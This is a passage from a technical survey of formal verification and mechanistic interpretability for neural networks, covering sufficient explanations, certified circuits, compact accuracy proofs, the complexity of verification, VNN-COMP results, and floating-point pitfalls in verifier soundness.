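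The order of the features can matter even more. On GTSRB, with the same 100-ReLU network and the same radius, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations of 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 287 with their own. An explanation found with a poor order is still sufficient, but because the result depends on the order, a pixel's presence in a minimal explanation is weak evidence of its importance. Finding a smallest explanation would remove some of this arbitrariness, but Wu and colleagues consider the search too computationally demanding for large networks and high-dimensional inputs. There may also be several smallest explanations, as at ε = 0.3 above.

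The smallest average explanation size in these experiments is 71 pixels, which is too many for a person to consider together. A picture of them is easier to take in than a list of numbers, and the pixels may form a recognisable shape. A large explanation may accurately reflect a network that relies on many pixels, or it may result from testing the pixels in a poor order or from an unfinished proof. Users can distinguish these causes only by trying other orders and checking which queries the verifier answered.

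### Inputs that never occur

The free features can take values that never occur together in real data. If a loan model's explanation fixes income and leaves age and years of employment free, the proof also has to cover 20-year-olds who have worked for 30 years. A proof of sufficiency that holds for every allowed input also holds for the realistic ones, but including impossible cases can make the explanation misleading or unnecessarily large.

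In the two-input network, suppose x₂ never exceeds 0.8 in real data when x₁ is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 would then keep y at 0.1 or more for every realistic input, so x₁ would settle the decision. The verifier rejects {x₁} only because of inputs such as (1, 1), which don't occur in the real data.

One reply is to keep the free features within a small radius of their original values. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier formal explanations for allowing every possible input, and claim that a suitable radius ensures that counterexamples come from the data distribution. That claim is too strong, because changing thousands of pixels independently, even slightly, can produce noise unlike anything in the data. A small radius also excludes many realistic changes, such as a shadow across a road sign. For the taxiing aircraft, Wu and colleagues suggest that a radius of 5% covers changes in brightness caused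 by the weather, but the weather would also change the pixels in the explanation, which the proof holds fixed.

A better reply is to describe the realistic inputs more precisely. For text, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that limits each free word to its closest neighbours among the tokens the model uses. For tabular data, the query can include known constraints, such as that years of employment can't exceed age minus 16. This constraint is a linear inequality, so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle it. No comparable set of rules describes all realistic photographs.

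## Can a claim about a network's internal mechanism be proved?

A sufficient explanation identifies the inputs that settle a decision and treats the network as a single block. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies the parts inside the network. It typically claims that a few components produce a certain behaviour or follow a particular algorithm, and the evidence usually comes from experiments on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to prove that a small part of a network gives nearly the same output as the whole. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn a description of a network's algorithm into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy.

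### Running a circuit beside its network

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. The components can be single units or larger parts, such as the filters of a convolutional network. To test a circuit, researchers replace the values of all the other components, which is called *patching*. Zero patching sets each value to 0, and mean patching sets each value to its average over a sample of inputs. If the output hardly changes, researchers consider the circuit faithful.

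The two-input network from the earlier sections computes y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Suppose the proposed circuit contains only h₁, and zero patching removes h₂. At (1, 0.5) the network returns 1 and the circuit returns 1.5, so the circuit is faithful at this input if the tolerance is 0.6. But the two outputs differ by h₂, which rises to 0.7 if both inputs increase by 0.1, so the circuit fails the same test at (1.1, 0.6).

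Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *input-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input within ε of the chosen examples. Because most verification queries concern one network, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network, with the same input going to both. Components outside the circuit are fixed at their patched values in the copy. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ for these inputs. If it succeeds, δ bounds the circuit's error as an explanation of the network on those inputs.

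Patching a component with 0 may give it a value that it never takes. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it remains faithful for every combination of values that the missing components can take together on a given set of inputs. To check this, the paired network receives two inputs. One varies over the set and passes through the full network, which supplies values for the missing components, while the other stays fixed and passes through the circuit. In the example, inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0.5) give values of h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The circuit's output at (1, 0.5) then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which is within 0.6 of the network's output.

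A circuit can easily achieve patching robustness when the set of inputs is small. In the example, even a circuit with no hidden units passes, because patching both units with values from one nearby input reproduces the network's output at that input, which is between 0.6 and 1.4. Hadad and colleagues can also require both kinds of robustness at once by linking three networks. In one such run, the algorithm removed every component from the circuit.

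### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to interpret, but a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a toy network with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR (written ⊕) of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two equal components cancel. The components are

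v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

Everything except v₁ cancels or is zero, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also returns x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
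| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} works because v₂ and v₃ cancel. Removing either one leaves the other uncancelled, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither half works alone, yet {v₁} is smaller still. (For quasi-minimality the paper's own example is v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network shows the difference, because it can lose v₆ but not v₁.)

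Stronger kinds of minimality take more queries to the verifier. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n queries. Trying to remove each component once takes n queries. Repeating this until no more components can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit, but may take on the order of n² queries.

### When adding components cannot break a circuit

For input features, one pass of the deletion algorithm was enough to find a minimal explanation, because fixing more features can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient. Circuits can lack this property, which Hadad and colleagues call *monotonicity*. In the XOR network, adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} makes it unfaithful. A ReLU network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x also lacks monotonicity. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, so the algorithm keeps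 all three, even though the last term alone is faithful.

If faithfulness is monotonic, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust, the inputs used for patching must include all those used for the comparison, and the network's activations must be *closed under concatenation*. This last condition means that if some components can take one set of values and other components can take another, a single input must produce both sets.

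The proof needs closure because patching mixes values from two inputs. When a component joins the circuit, it takes its value from the input under test, while the components still outside take theirs from another input. The check on the smaller circuit took all the outside values from one input, so it covers this mixture only if a single input can produce it.

Taken literally, closure is almost impossible in a network with two or more hidden layers. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so first-layer values from one input can't occur together with second-layer values from another unless the second layer is constant over the whole set. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the circuits found in such networks are subset-minimal. The circuits' faithfulness doesn't depend on the theorem, because the verifier checks each circuit directly.

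Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest circuit using *blocking sets*, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Suppose a network needs component a and at least one of b and c. Its smallest blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each, so the smallest ones are {a, b} and {a, c}. If the list of blocking sets is incomplete, the same calculation still gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tested all groups of up to three components, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the simple one-pass method matched the lower limit.

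### Certified circuits in small vision models

Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by sampling. Both methods remove components one at a time with zero patching. The sampling method keeps a removal if the circuit stays within the tolerance on three example images, while the certified method also requires a proof for every image within ε of them. The components are single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, where TaxiNet is the aircraft taxiing task. Times and sizes in the table are averages per circuit:

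| Dataset | Components in network | Time, sampled | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Time, certified | Size, certified | Robust, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

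The certified circuits score 100% by construction, because the algorithm removes a component only after the verifier has proved the removal safe. The sampled circuits score low partly because the sampling method is a weak baseline. It keeps removing components until little of the tolerance is left, so a tiny change to an image can use up the rest. Sampling with a stricter tolerance, or with deliberately perturbed images, might score much higher and use far less computation than the certified method, but it would still not provide a proof.

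The guarantee is also loose enough that a "faithful" circuit could predict a different class from the network. For the three classification tasks, it covers only the logit of the correct class, which may differ from the network's by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB. In another MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the predicted class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. This time 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits were more than twice as large, averaging 12.0 units against 5.2.

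The size of a certified circuit also depends on ε. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST increased the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 units.

The patching experiments gave similar results. On MNIST, 58% of the circuits found with zero patching and 56% of those found with mean patching were patching-robust. The certified circuits were slightly smaller, at 17.0 units compared with 20.0 for zero patching and 19.2 for mean patching. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, and certification took an average of 90 minutes per circuit.

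*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, about how a circuit is found. Its method runs a circuit-discovery algorithm on random variations of a dataset and uses the results to decide which components to include. It then certifies that these decisions would stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The chosen components may still match the network poorly.

### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

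A certified circuit identifies a sufficient set of components but gives no description of what they compute. Gross and colleagues start from such a description and use it to write a program that computes a lower bound on the network's true accuracy from its weights. They prove that the bound holds for any weights, so it is valid even if the description is wrong, although a wrong description tends to give a bound too low to be useful.

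They tested the idea on a transformer with a single attention step and no feed-forward part, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. From the weights, they inferred a simple algorithm in which the model gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of order, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so if the input is 50 and three copies of 49, the 50 receives about 53% of the attention.

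One way to prove the accuracy is to run the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact figure but uses no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues compared it with 101 other strategies, measuring the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the program. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
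|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the attention step outputs a weighted average. To prove that the model is right on an input such as (12, 30, 50, 7), it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same maximum and last number, such as (12, 12, 50, 7) and (30, 30, 50, 7). The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly affects the model. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage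 points lower.

The sub-cubic proofs use more of the algorithm. Numbers well below the maximum receive almost no attention, so the program can treat each as if it were the most harmful one. It can also bound the copying step separately from the direct path, which carries the last number around the attention step. Some strategies go further and replace the table of attention scores with its *rank-one* approximation, in which each score is a factor for the last number times a factor for the number being scored. The approximation is good because the table's largest rank-one component is about 620 times the size of the next.

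Bounding the parts of a score separately can make the bound much looser. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. The first is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The second is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, in both cases plus or minus 1 depending on another variable, z. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1, because they occur at different values of y. The averaging trick moves the second part's average over z into the first part, which makes the first part 10 for both values of y. The remainder is at least −1, so the bound becomes 9. In the experiment, this trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

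### Using proofs to judge explanations

Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the proof's bound comes to the true accuracy. Both measures are needed because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation, while proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. They also count an explanation's *unexplained dimensions*, the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions hold. This number fell from about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive proof to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the others.

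A more accurate explanation gave a tighter bound even when proof length stayed the same. Among proofs that used the rank-one approximation, models whose attention scores were closer to rank one tended to have tighter bounds. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

But the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging trick doubled the bound without reducing the number of unexplained dimensions, so a poor bound may come from a clumsy proof of a good explanation. A good bound also doesn't guarantee new insight. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from their proofs, and they could not find a much shorter way to check the copying step.

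The approach could still help to choose between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe how two research teams published plausible but inconsistent accounts of how the same model worked. The model was trained on *group operations*, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as performing one shuffle of a deck after another. Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others then applied compact proofs to the problem and, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), showed that a more detailed explanation of these networks gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. Yip and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock.

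Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods, using criteria from the philosophy of science such as accuracy and simplicity, and find compact proofs promising. Jaburi helped develop the approach, so this assessment is not independent. The successful examples are all small networks trained on mathematical tasks, for which researchers could work out the whole algorithm and write the proof by hand.

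### Small errors that add up

No explanation accounts for every weight, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left over. If 100 leftover errors are each 0.01 in size with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a sum of 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single attention step. The attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices that is very close to rank one. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless. Multiplying out the matrices first solves the problem but makes the proof longer. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. One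 suggestion is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine, which would give up certainty.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer can at most double an existing error and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers, the bound on the total error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the actual errors cancel almost completely.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* encounters this obstacle in language models. It aims to replace handwritten proofs with ones built from a *crosscoder*, a separate network trained to describe the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a small number of learned features. The proof bounds the difference between the model and this description one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the previous error by the most that the layer can amplify it, then adds a new error. The method works in principle,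 but the bound for a complete model is so loose that it is vacuous, and only the bounds for individual feed-forward layers are informative.

New error arises partly because several features act on the same unit, and the unit's response to them together differs from the sum of its responses to each. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each unit supplied on average 30% of the total feature strength. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. The penalty reduces one term in the bound but does not stop errors from growing between layers.

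### Narrower proofs for language models

One way to prevent errors from building up is to prove something about each layer separately. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study two kinds of substitute networks used to interpret language models. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and a *transcoder* imitates a feed-forward layer in the same way. Researchers often treat these features as the model's own, which is justified only if the substitute closely matches the model.

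Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the largest difference between the model and its substitute, an autoencoder, when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder typically stays within 1 of the model in every coordinate. Changing the words moved the model's own activations by similar amounts, so the match is not close. The match was worse in later layers. Looser proofs can't explain this, because direct searches for bad inputs also found larger differences there.

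Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to take the verifier's bounds into account reduced the proved difference by about 90%. But the features remained unstable. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after changes of wording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

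These proofs do not yet connect the layers. A full proof would start with the allowed sentences and enclose all the activations they could produce at each later layer, but verifiers cannot do this for a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff instead compute activations for altered sentences and have the verifier cover all weighted averages of those activations. An altered sentence they did not run through the model could produce activations outside this set.

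Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, test claims about individual *attention heads*, the attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. Earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern every time and head 0.1 did so 36 times. Zhang and colleagues then tried to prove that each head's strongest attention target would stay the same under any change of up to 0.0005 in each coordinate of the token vectors. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1.

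The proof for the first layer follows from the attention formula. Softmax preserves order, so the method only has to show that the target's score stays above every other score. Each score is a product of two vectors that depend on the input, and the method bounds this product directly. If the proof fails, head 0.1 may still keep its target. The guarantee also covers only changes too small to replace a word. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

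For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate all preceding layers with one linear function. They estimate the approximation's error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case even with a large safety factor. They also give a looser alternative that is fully proved, but their main results for deeper layers use the sampled estimate.

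## What do these guarantees cost?

The computation a guarantee requires depends mainly on the set of inputs it covers. For one input, finding an exact formula takes little more computation than running the network. For a *full-dimensional set*, which has some width in every direction, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network. This is why certifying a circuit in a small vision network took minutes or hours, while computing the local formula Wx + b takes a fraction of a second.

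### From one input to a whole set

The network on which Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI takes about 247,000 multiplications to run once. Backpropagation needs about the same number for the gradient of each output, so the ten rows of W take about 2.5 million. Subtracting Wx from the output then gives b. This method gives the local formula but not the boundaries of the region where it holds. OpenBox uses 36.6 million multiplications, but it also gives these boundaries, as an inequality for each of the 484 hidden units.

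For a fixed depth, the number of pieces that ExactLine has to follow along a line is polynomial in layer width. A full-dimensional set has no such limit, because N undecided units can produce up to 2ᴺ activation patterns.

| Guarantee for a ReLU network | Inputs covered | Worst-case cost of known methods |
|---|---|---|
| Local formula | one input | one evaluation and one gradient per output |
| Local formula with its boundaries | one linear region | also one linear formula per hidden unit |
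| Exact output along a line | a line segment | polynomial in the width, for a fixed depth |
| Verified property or error bound | a full-dimensional set | exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | a full-dimensional set | one verifier query per feature |
| Smallest sufficient explanation | a full-dimensional set | exponentially many verifier queries |
| Locally minimal certified circuit | a full-dimensional set | on the order of n² verifier queries for n components |
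| Exact Shapley values | one input, with every set of its n features hidden in turn | 2ⁿ sets of features |
| List of all linear regions | the whole input space | exponential in the number of units |

The table describes known methods. To show that no method could do much better, researchers use complexity theory.

### Why verification is NP-complete

A problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

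In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input violates the property being verified. It is in NP because the activation pattern of a counterexample can serve as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can find a counterexample.

To show that the problem is also as hard as any in NP, one translates a known NP-complete problem into a question about a network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a set of test problems built this way from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

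The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. One way to build the rest is to give the clause above the hidden unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

This equals 1 if x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, which is the only case that makes the clause false, and 0 in the other seven cases. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so for true-or-false inputs it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

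The network must also rule out values between 0 and 1. For each variable, two more hidden units compute

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that always answered this query in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

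The network is small, with one hidden layer of one unit per clause and two per variable. The problem is hard because each way of assigning true or false to the variables has its own activation pattern. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and a solution may exist in only one of them.

Computing approximate answers is still hard in the worst case. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that finding a network's largest output to within a given error is also NP-complete. It is an open question whether any algorithm can answer every exact query about networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

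### Problems harder than a single query

Finding a smallest sufficient explanation involves searching for a set of at most k features and, for each candidate set, checking that no values of the remaining features change the prediction. Problems of this form, where some choice must work for every response, belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that for ReLU networks with binary inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. They also showed that it takes only polynomial time for a single linear threshold unit, because one can rank the features by how far each could move the score towards the opposite prediction.

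A network's structure can therefore matter more than its size. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends the ranking idea to networks that score each feature separately and add up the scores. After some preparatory queries on the parts that compute these scores, the number of further queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

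Bassan, Amir and Katz proved in 2024 that, for neural networks, a smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find for all inputs at once than for a single input, under standard assumptions about complexity classes. A set that is sufficient for all inputs must determine the prediction at every one of them. It therefore has to include every feature that can change the prediction at some input, and it can leave out the rest. This means there is only one minimal set, and testing each feature once is enough to find it.

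The result may be less useful, though. In the three-input network from the section on sufficient explanations, fixing x₁ alone guarantees the prediction at (1, 1, 1). But each of the three features can change the prediction at some input, so the set that is sufficient for every input contains all three.

Computing exact Shapley values can be at least as hard as counting the solutions to a formula. The class *#P* contains problems of counting solutions, such as how many true-or-false choices satisfy a formula. These are at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists. Suppose the 3-SAT network is changed slightly so that it outputs ReLU(y₁), which is 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 if any is false. Its average over all 2ⁿ true-or-false inputs is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. The interventional Shapley values for any input add up to the output minus this average, so computing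 them exactly would also give the number of solutions.

In 2021, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a general version of this link, showing that when features are independent, computing Shapley values exactly is as hard as computing the model's average output. Arenas and colleagues found a large class of Boolean circuits, including decision trees, for which exact Shapley values take polynomial time. Counting linear regions is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in #P.

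Circuit discovery is hard for a different reason, which is the number of possible circuits. Checking whether a circuit reproduces the network's output at a single input takes only one run of the circuit and one of the network. But the MNIST network of Hadad and colleagues has 34 components, and so 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that finding the smallest faithful circuit is NP-hard even for one input. Finding a circuit that is certified on a full-dimensional set requires both this search and hard verifier queries.

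### Worst cases and actual networks

These theorems show that, if P and NP differ, no algorithm is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, and 186 queries about them have become a standard test. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

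Some verifiers could handle even the networks built from 3-SAT at moderate sizes. The competition used 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers answered every query correctly. This is consistent with the theorem because random formulas of this size are not the hardest possible.

The number of inputs matters as well as the number of units. For a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of regions one hidden layer can make is polynomial in its number of units. The reduction from 3-SAT avoids this limit by adding an input for each variable. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can also make progress by splitting the input box into smaller boxes.

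Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. For any number c,

a = ReLU(a − c) − ReLU(c − a) + c.

If a unit is always on within the allowed set, a verifier never has to split it. Replacing the unit with the right-hand side leaves the network's output unchanged but gives the verifier two undecided units if a can be above or below c. Another benchmark in the competition, ReluSplitter, uses this general idea to turn existing problems into harder ones about equivalent networks. The best verifier answered 171 queries, or 77.7%. Because equivalent networks can differ in how hard they are to verify, a long verification time is weak evidence that a network's behaviour is complicated.

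### What verifiers can do in practice

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, runs all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which may add up to six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxations with branch and bound and runs most of the work on a graphics processor. Its results show how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty:

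| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

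VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries let only one pixel change. A small change leaves few ReLUs undecided, however large the network is. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers, and the verifier still failed on more than a third of their queries. These percentages don't estimate success on typical images, because the last three benchmarks leave out queries that a simple method could already prove and, for the transformers, queries with easily found counterexamples.

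*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 queries. VGG16 was still the largest network, and α,β-CROWN came first again. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second.

Explaining a network may be impractical even when verifying it is practical, because the deletion algorithm needs one query per feature. An image with 3,072 inputs could take 3.6 days if every query ran to a 100-second limit. For VGG16, at 20 minutes per query, the same calculation gives 5.7 years. Testing pixels in groups, as FaVeX does, doesn't remove this worst case.

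A published algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. The 2025 benchmark SoundnessBench contains only false properties, each with a counterexample that is hard to find. The verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 of the 50 properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

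### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

The theorems behind most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring values in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million has no effect.

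Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, the output equals x for any x between 0.5 and 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 100 million and the output is 0, so the proof holds for the mathematical function but not for the program. Claims of pointwise or regional equality have the same problem, because Wx + b and the original network perform their operations in different orders and their computed outputs usually differ slightly.

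Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller than this, but they can still matter when a property only just holds. In 2020, Jia and Rinard searched for images where the robustness certified by a complete verifier barely held. Near these images, they found inputs that the network misclassified when run, although the verifier had ruled out such inputs. They also showed how to construct networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

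The competition ran into the same problem in 2025. Some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the verifier NNV came first under strict scoring, with 190 properties reported as proved. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, 19 of those claims counted as wrong and NNV came last. Rounding may not be the only cause, because NNV also has a method for large networks whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

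For 2026, the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, and they recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not be used to penalise another tool. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the results in borderline cases still depend on it.

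Some verifiers guard against errors in their own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds contain the output of the real-number network. Szász and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that these bounds might not contain the output of the deployed program, which depends on the precision and order of its operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour when deployed, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

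These networks were designed to deceive, so they don't show that proofs about ordinary networks often fail. They matter most when the person supplying the network has a reason to cheat, as a company seeking certification might.

A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds at every layer by the largest rounding error the deployed network could make there. In the example above, this error can be as large as 4, so the verifier would no longer prove that y is at least 0.5. The wider bounds also make some true properties impossible to prove. A more precise method is to fix the hardware and the order of operations and then model every rounding step, but Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed programs are much harder to compute. Networks that use only integers avoid the problem, because integer sums are exact in any order as long as they don't overflow.

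## What survives when the activation function is smooth?

The exact formulas and complete proofs described so far rely on units that switch between straight pieces. Sigmoid, GELU and Swish units never switch, and their slopes change a little with every change in the input. Suppose the two-input network from the earlier sections uses Swish, u · sigmoid(u), in place of ReLU:

h₁ = Swish(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = Swish(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

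y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The gradient of y is (0.74, −2.22) at (1, 0.5) and (0.69, −2.08) at (0.9, 0.5). In the ReLU version, the gradient is (1, −3) at both points.

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish are all *analytic*, which means that near any point a power series reproduces the function exactly. A network built from linear layers and analytic activations is analytic too, and if it is linear on any full-dimensional region, however small, it is the same linear function everywhere. For example, a network that computes Swish(x) − Swish(−x) is linear everywhere, because the result equals x for every x. But if a smooth network of this kind computes anything nonlinear, no linear model can match it exactly on any full-dimensional region.

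The tangent at a point still matches the network there, and its error nearby can be bounded. The second derivative of Swish is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so at a distance r from the point, the tangent to a single Swish unit is off by at most r²/4, or 0.0025 for r = 0.1.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

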